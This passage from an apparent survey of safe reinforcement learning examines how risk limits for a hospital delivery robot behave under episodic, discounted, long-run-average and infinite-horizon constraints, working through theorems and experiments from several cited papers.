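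The estimates contain errors, so the guarantee allows an excess of

c̄ = b₁ + e + (√p·b₂ + e)² / (2α(β − Lh))

Here b₁ bounds the bias in the estimate of V, b₂ bounds the bias in each coordinate of the gradient, e allows for sampling error, p is the number of policy parameters, and L limits how fast the true gradient can change. If the first policy is safe, and each update has at most a δ′ chance of an error larger than allowed, then

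P(no policy in K updates exceeds the limit by more than c̄) ≥ 1 − Kδ′

The probability is over the runs used for training. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks towards c̄ instead. The theorem also assumes that at every stage some update satisfies the condition.

More runs reduce e but not the biases b₁ and b₂. The engineers can lower the limit by c̄ to make up for both. With a trip limit of 1%, this works only if c̄ is well below 1%. Even then, the guarantee limits each policy's risk but doesn't rule out unsafe trips.

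Mestres and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which learned to walk, crawl and squat, and on a small Crazyflie drone that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the policies only in simulation, then ran them on the physical robots. In simulation, the algorithm violated the safety limits much less often than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, when both had the same reward for the humanoid's tasks. On hardware, the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

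The theorem doesn't explain these results, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. The tests used too few runs and step sizes that didn't meet its conditions, and there are no tight bounds on the biases of the estimates. The neural network for squatting has more than 160,000 parameters, and training took about 6,000 updates. If no coordinate of a sampled gradient exceeds 1 and e is 0.1, the theorem requires more than 800 million episodes per update for 95% confidence over all the updates. In the test, each update used half a second of experience from each of 4,096 simulated robots. With α = 0.00002, an e of 0.1 also adds at least 250 to c̄, although the discounted safety cost can't exceed 100.

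The tests also used the discounted expected-cost limit described earlier instead of the trip limit. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, a nominal limit of 10% only bounds the chance of an unsafe episode below about 300%, which guarantees nothing. The robot results are evidence that the method works well in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee the low violation rates that were measured. Any violations during training happened in the simulator, where nobody could get hurt.

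### A certificate from a barrier function

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the chance of reaching an unsafe state with a barrier function. This function, B, gives every state a score that is never negative. The score is at most b₀ at the start and at least u in every unsafe state, and on average it rises by at most c per step. A theorem from 1967 then gives

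P(unsafe state within H steps) ≤ (b₀ + cH) / u

Suppose we freeze the score as soon as a run becomes unsafe. After H steps, the average score across runs is at most b₀ + cH, and every unsafe run ends with a score of at least u, so the probability that a run becomes unsafe is at most (b₀ + cH)/u. With b₀ = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and u = 1, this bound is 2% for 100 steps and 11% for 1,000. If c is zero, the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps.

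The barrier replaces the table of risks, so the method can handle continuous states. The method estimates the average next score from samples, using a kernel to share information between similar states, and adds an allowance for error that shrinks as 1/√N with N samples. This gives a lower bound, at a chosen level of confidence over the data, on the probability that the final policy stays safe.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated control tasks. The certified probability of a safe run ranged from 57.2% for a car climbing a hill to 97.2% for an inverted pendulum. Only the pendulum's certificate would meet a 4% limit on unsafe runs. The final policies had an average safety cost of zero on five of the tasks, so the certificates may greatly understate how safe the policies are.

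The certified probabilities could also be too high if Majumdar and colleagues' program computes c with the formula they give. The limit on the average rise has to hold in every state, so c must be at least as large as the average rise in the worst state, but the formula takes a minimum over states.

The certificate covers only the policy the algorithm returns. During training, the algorithm searches for a safer action only after the system has entered an unsafe state. The number of violations ranged from 24 for the inverted pendulum to 105,113 for a four-legged robot that trained for 600,000 steps.

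## How long each promise lasts

The guarantees so far cover a step, a trip or a fixed number of learning episodes, but a hospital may use its robot for twenty years. The protection a limit gives over those years depends on the unit of time it applies to. Suppose the robot has finished learning and each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe.

| Quantity the engineers might limit | Value for this robot |
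|---|---|
| Long-run share of steps that are unsafe | 0.1% |
| Chance of an unsafe step in a trip of 100 steps | 9.5% |
| Discounted cost of the first unsafe step, with γ = 0.99 | 0.091 |
| Chance of an unsafe step if the robot never stops running | 100% |

The robot drives in the same way in every row.

### Limits that start again with every trip

An episodic limit applies to one run, and each new run starts with a new allowance. If each of the robot's trips independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 1,000 trips will include ten unsafe ones on average, and the chance of having none is about 0.004%. After 69 trips, which takes until the fourth day at 20 trips a day, the robot is more likely than not to have had an unsafe one.

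The engineers could instead treat all 1,000 trips as one episode of 100,000 steps. A 1% limit would then cover the whole period, and each trip could have a risk of only about 0.001%. But the limit would lapse at the first failure, so a near miss on the second trip would leave the robot with no safety limit for the remaining 998. With short episodes, the limit applies again soon after a failure, but the robot also gets a new 1% allowance for every trip.

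Starting again assumes that the system can recover from every failure. After a near miss, the robot can drive back to the pharmacy. If it knocks a patient over and breaks their hip, staff can return it there, but the model's reset applies only to the robot and does not undo the injury.

The robot may not return to the same condition either. If its brakes wear and the risk of an unsafe trip rises steadily from 1% to 2% over the 1,000 trips, about 15 trips are unsafe instead of ten. A theorem that assumes every episode starts from the same state applies to this robot only if the hospital services the brakes before the wear affects safety.

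### Discounting as a random lifetime

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, show that discounting costs is equivalent to giving the run a random lifetime. Suppose step 0 always takes place. After every step, the run continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot has done. It reaches step k only if it continues k times in a row, so

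P(run reaches step k) = γ^k

The expected total cost over this lifetime, without any discounting, is

Σ P(run reaches step k) · E[c_k] = Σ γ^k · E[c_k]

which is the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, the average lifetime is 100 steps, and about half of all runs end within 69.

The discounted cost of the first failure is therefore the chance that a failure comes before the random ending. For the robot in the table, the chance that the first failure comes at step k is 0.999^k × 0.001, which gives

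Σ 0.99^k × 0.999^k × 0.001 = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.091

This robot would satisfy a limit of 0.1, because about 91% of the imagined runs end before an unsafe step. The real robot doesn't stop at a random step, and if the hospital never retires it, it is certain to take an unsafe step eventually.

Discounting gives late failures little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is always safe for 459 steps and always fails at the next one has a discounted cost of 0.99^459, just under 0.01, so it would meet a 1% limit.

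A realistic lifetime requires a γ very close to 1. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a system that acts once an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. At that γ, the discounted cost of the first failure for the robot in the table rises from 0.091 to 0.998. To bring that cost down to 0.01, the engineers would have to cut the risk per step to about one in 49 million.

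Researchers often use discounting for a mathematical reason instead. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a discount factor γ because the repeated calculation of its safety values might not converge without one, and then interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. That interpretation is valid for any γ below 1, even when the lifetime it implies is unrealistic, such as 100 steps for a hospital robot.

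*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant γ may also describe the ending badly if the ending depends on states or actions. For example, a hospital would probably withdraw a robot after a serious accident. A constant γ also implies that a robot that has worked for ten years has the same expected remaining life as a new one, although old robots break down more often.

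Discounting can favour a riskier policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that counts only the system's first safe arrival at a base and is higher for an earlier arrival. Suppose a short route to the base takes 10 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, while a longer one takes 30 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route has a value of 0.95 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.86 and the long one 0.99 × 0.99^30 ≈ 0.73, so a system that maximises this value takes the riskier route.

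Discounting is the right choice if someone really might switch the robot off at any step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets a similar discounted problem as maximising the chance of reaching the target before both extinction and a random deadline. If there is no such deadline, discounting favours reaching the target sooner for no reason.

The random ending can also form part of the constraint. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require

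(1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(survival up to step t) ≥ ρ

The left-hand side is the chance of surviving up to a randomly drawn step. If any unsafe step ends survival, this chance is 0.909 for the robot in the table, which meets a requirement of ρ = 0.9. Milosevic and colleagues describe their constraint as an average of survival over the random horizon, which doesn't guarantee safety at every point in time. Survival is also defined within the model, so an unsafe step may end the run in the calculation while the physical system carries on.

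### What a long-run average allows

A limit on the long-run average needs neither trips nor a discount factor. It requires

(1/T) · E[c_1 + … + c_T] to approach a value of at most 0.001 as T grows

A limit of 1,000 unsafe steps per million does not restrict when they occur. If the million steps make up 10,000 trips, the unsafe steps could be spread over 1,000 trips or fill just ten.

The limit is also unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period. If a robot is unsafe at every step of its first year and safe from then on, its long-run average is zero. Reinhardt and colleagues criticise average cost in general for the same reason. The gain-based condition for conservative learning had this weakness too.

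Discounting has the opposite weakness, because it gives little weight to costs far in the future. Suppose a robot is safe for 1,000 steps and unsafe at every step after that. When γ is 0.99, its discounted average cost, (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · E[c_k], is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. This is far below 0.001, although in the long run almost every step is unsafe.

An average limit can also let one group bear all the risk for a long time. Suppose the robot can work in ward A, where it saves two seconds per step and 0.2% of steps are unsafe, or in ward B, where it saves one second per step and every step is safe. Moving between the wards takes one step and saves no time. Under a limit of 0.1%, the robot saves the most time by spending half its time in each ward and moving as rarely as possible. If it moves once in a million steps on average, the patients in ward A face twice the permitted rate for about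 a million steps at a time.

### Learning in a single run

A robot can learn under an average limit without ever starting again. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study a learner that makes one run of T steps. The learner knows the reward and the cost of every action in every state, but not the transition probabilities. In the robot's terms, the violation after T steps is

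(number of unsafe steps) − 0.001 · T

In this formula, safe periods can cancel unsafe ones, as in the weak violation of the episodic theorems. The formula counts the unsafe steps that actually happen, while the episodic bounds cover the expected costs of the learner's policies.

The algorithm adds the running violation, z, to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. In place of Sauté RL's infinite penalty, Yu and colleagues use one that grows gradually:

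- Φ(z) = 0 if z is zero or negative
- Φ(z) = Λz² / (2W) if z is between 0 and W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z is above W

Here W is √T and Λ is 2/m, where m is the margin by which some policy's average cost is below the limit. At each step, the algorithm subtracts any increase in Φ from the reward and adds any decrease. These changes add up to the final value of Φ, so the learner's total over the run is its actual reward minus that value. With a million steps and m = 0.0005, one more unsafe step at violation z lowers this total by about 4z, up to 4,000, while the reward for a step is at most 1.

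The penalty rule of Yu and colleagues is fixed, and the learner can calculate z exactly, so it has to learn only the original transition probabilities. When an algorithm instead adjusts a weight on cost, each adjustment changes the rewards it uses for planning, which makes its errors harder to control.

Over a run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the number of unsafe steps is at most 0.001·T plus an excess of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret is also of order √T. No algorithm can improve on √T for both the excess and the regret at once, except by logarithmic factors. An efficient algorithm from 2022 for the same kind of problem has bounds of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the 0.001·T limit allows 1,000 unsafe steps.

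The factor in front of √T is large, however, because it includes S²A, which is 5,000 for 50 states and two actions. If we ignore the other factors, the bound on the excess is larger than T for the first 25 million steps and falls below the permitted 0.001·T only after 25 trillion. The number of calculations grows as S²A·T^(5/2), or about 5 × 10^18 for a million steps. In simulations of 32,000 steps on a small problem, the algorithm did better than the bound guarantees, with both regret and violation growing more slowly than T. One of the older algorithms in the comparison earned more than the best policy that meets the limit, but its violation grew in proportion to T.

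The theorem also assumes a "weakly communicating" MDP, in which the states fall into two groups. Within one group, some policy leads from any state to any other. The other group contains states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. The four-state hospital doesn't qualify, because a robot at the crossing can never get back to the lobby. It would meet this condition if staff always took the robot back to the lobby from the crossing and the ward. So even for a run without resets, the theorem requires a way back from every failure that the robot can keep having.

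The guarantees can be stronger if every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. Yu and colleagues list a 2022 algorithm that, under this assumption, keeps constraint violation bounded by a constant, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner needs to know in advance the length T of the run, the margin m, and the spans of the best policy's bias functions, which measure how much the starting state can affect the policy's total reward and cost. The engineers therefore have to decide how long the robot will run before it starts. The margin can't exceed the limit on unsafe steps, so it is at most 0.001 here, which makes the factor of 1/m in the regret bound at least 1,000.

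Yu and colleagues also assume that some stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is optimal. The example with two wards violates this assumption, because moving less often always saves slightly more time, but a robot that never moves can't divide its time between the wards. The linear programme for long-run averages includes some combinations of visits that no stationary policy achieves, such as half the time in each ward with no moves. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that the programme's optimal value is still correct, because stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to it. The paper also proves that a suitable penalty on cost gives the same optimal value. Its learning algorithm uses such a penalty and has regret and violation of order T^(2/3), for problems in which known features describe the states and actions.

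### Staying safe for ever

An infinite-horizon chance constraint makes a much stronger promise:

P(no unsafe step, ever) ≥ 1 − ε

Let q_h again be the risk at step h given that all earlier steps were safe. The chance of staying safe forever is the infinite product (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)(1 − q_3)…. If every q_h is below 1, this product is positive only when the sum q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + … is finite.

The risks must therefore shrink fast enough to keep their sum finite. If q_h is 0.006/h², they add up to just under 0.01, so the chance of ever failing is below 1%. If q_h is 0.01/h, the sum grows without limit and the system is certain to fail eventually. Even then, the chance of a failure within a million steps is about 13%, and it reaches one half only after about 10^30 steps. For a robot with a working life of twenty years, the risk over those years may matter more than whether it would eventually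 fail.

Cordiano and colleagues give a condition under which the risks shrink fast enough even when the disturbances have no maximum size. Let x_t be the system's distance from a resting point, and suppose the controller ensures that

E[x_t²] ≤ b · r^t · x_0²

for constants b and r, with r below 1. If every unsafe state is at least a distance u from the resting point, Markov's inequality bounds the risk at step t by b·r^t·x_0²/u². Adding up the steps gives

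P(ever unsafe) ≤ b · x_0² / (u² · (1 − r))

With b = 1, r = 0.5 and u = 1 metre, a robot that starts 5 centimetres from the resting point has at most a 0.5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. The bound is 2% if it starts 10 centimetres away, although the true risk may be much lower.

The condition requires disturbances to fade as the system settles. This can happen if their size is proportional to the distance from the resting point, or if their variance decays over time. The hospital robot doesn't meet the condition while making deliveries, because people are as likely to step out of doorways on its last trip as on its first.

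To have any chance of staying safe for ever, a system whose random disturbances don't fade needs a set of safe states that it is certain never to leave once inside. Tkachev and Abate (2012) call such a set absorbing in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*. Their result covers a closed and bounded safe region and a system whose next-state probabilities vary continuously with its current state. If the region contains no absorbing set, the chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state.

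The proof also shows how fast the chance of staying safe falls. Without an absorbing set, there is some number of steps over which that chance is below 1 by a fixed amount, even from the best starting state. The same limit applies to each later block of that many steps, so the limits multiply as they would over separate runs. If the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at most 99% from any starting state, the chance of staying safe for a million is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

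This agrees with the condition of Cordiano and colleagues. If the disturbances are proportional to the distance from the resting point, a system that reaches that point receives no more disturbances, so the point is an absorbing set. For the hospital robot, an absorbing set might be the courtyard with a charging point, provided nobody can ever come in.

An infinite-horizon guarantee is extremely sensitive to model errors. Tkachev and Abate show that an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can reduce the chance of staying safe forever from 100% to zero. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance at each step that someone gets into the courtyard and too close to the robot. A model that leaves this out is almost exactly right at every step, and the true risk over a million steps is only about 0.1%. But an unsafe step is certain to happen eventually. Like an almost-sure limit,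 an infinite-horizon guarantee therefore has to rest on a fact about the world, such as a locked gate.

Absorbing sets are difficult to find in continuous systems, and the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) says the literature offered no computational method for finding them. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, make the search easier by assuming the engineers know the dynamics and the full range of possible disturbances, but not how likely each disturbance is. They prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set the system can't leave under any possible disturbance.

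The engineers can look for this set without any data. They search for a function v that is negative outside the safe region and that, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative under every possible disturbance. A system that starts where v is nonnegative then can't leave the safe region.

Data are necessary only for the journey to this set. Wu and colleagues use samples of the disturbances to fit another function that should grow by at least a fixed factor at every step until the system arrives. Because the function has a maximum, the journey can take at most K steps. If the function grows as required with probability at least 1 − e at each step, the guarantee is

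P_samples [ from every certified start, P(safe for ever) ≥ (1 − e)^K ] ≥ 1 − δ

If the function starts at a tenth of its maximum and grows by 10% per step, K is 25. To keep the lifetime risk at 1%, e must be about 0.04%. If the function has 20 adjustable coefficients and δ is 5%, the method needs about 115,000 samples. The risk doesn't accumulate after 25 steps because the system can't leave the invariant set. δ accounts for randomness in the samples, and (1 − e)^K accounts separately for chance events during those steps. The method may fail to certify any starting state outside the invariant set.

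A system can stay safe for ever while it keeps moving. Cordiano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that always moves 0.8 units per step and had to avoid an obstacle for ever with a probability of at least 90%. Random disturbances push it by at most 0.3 units in each direction. If it steers towards its target at every step, it eventually stays within about 1.2 units of the target, while the obstacle is 3 units away. It can therefore take the full 10% risk while getting past the obstacle and face no risk afterwards. If the disturbances had the same spread but no maximum, no steering rule could meet the 90% requirement.

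### What the designer has to state

A risk limit of "at most 1%" is incomplete without a period. At 20 trips a day, a robot makes 7,300 trips a year. A 1% limit over one year allows a risk of about 0.00014% per trip, and the same limit over twenty years allows about 0.000007% per trip. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is at most 1%, the engineers would need 299 robot-years without a failure, or about 2.2 million trips. The calculation also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same for the whole period, but a hospital is likely to move wards and rebuild corridors within twenty years.

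The designer also has to specify what happens after a failure. The infinite-horizon constraint of Cordiano and colleagues lapses at the first violation, as a limit on a single trip does, but the run never ends. A violation as minor as a near miss in the first week would therefore remove the limit for as long as the robot operates.

The hospital could instead start a new run after each failure, with a new 1% limit on ever failing again. The chance of a first failure is still at most 1%, and the chance of a second is at most 0.01%. This is much stricter than giving the robot a new allowance for every trip, whether or not it has failed. But the robot must be able to meet the new limit from wherever the failure leaves it. The designer therefore has to specify who returns the robot, to what state, and which harms the return doesn't undo.

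Someone also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average risk over all destinations or to the risk at each one. Under a 1% average limit, the ten unsafe trips in 1,000 could all affect one ward, if that ward receives 100 of the trips at a risk of 10% each and the other 900 trips are safe. A separate 1% limit for each ward would prevent this. The guarantees of Cordiano and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues apply to each starting state separately, so safe starting states can't make up for dangerous ones.

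Even separate limits for each ward don't account for how often a person meets the robot. Suppose every trip passes the same 20 patients, and an unsafe trip endangers one of them at random. If the trip risk is 1%, a patient present for one trip has a risk of 0.05%, while a patient present for 200 trips has a risk of about 9.5%. To promise the second patient a risk of at most 1% over the whole stay, the hospital would have to cut the trip risk to about 0.1%.
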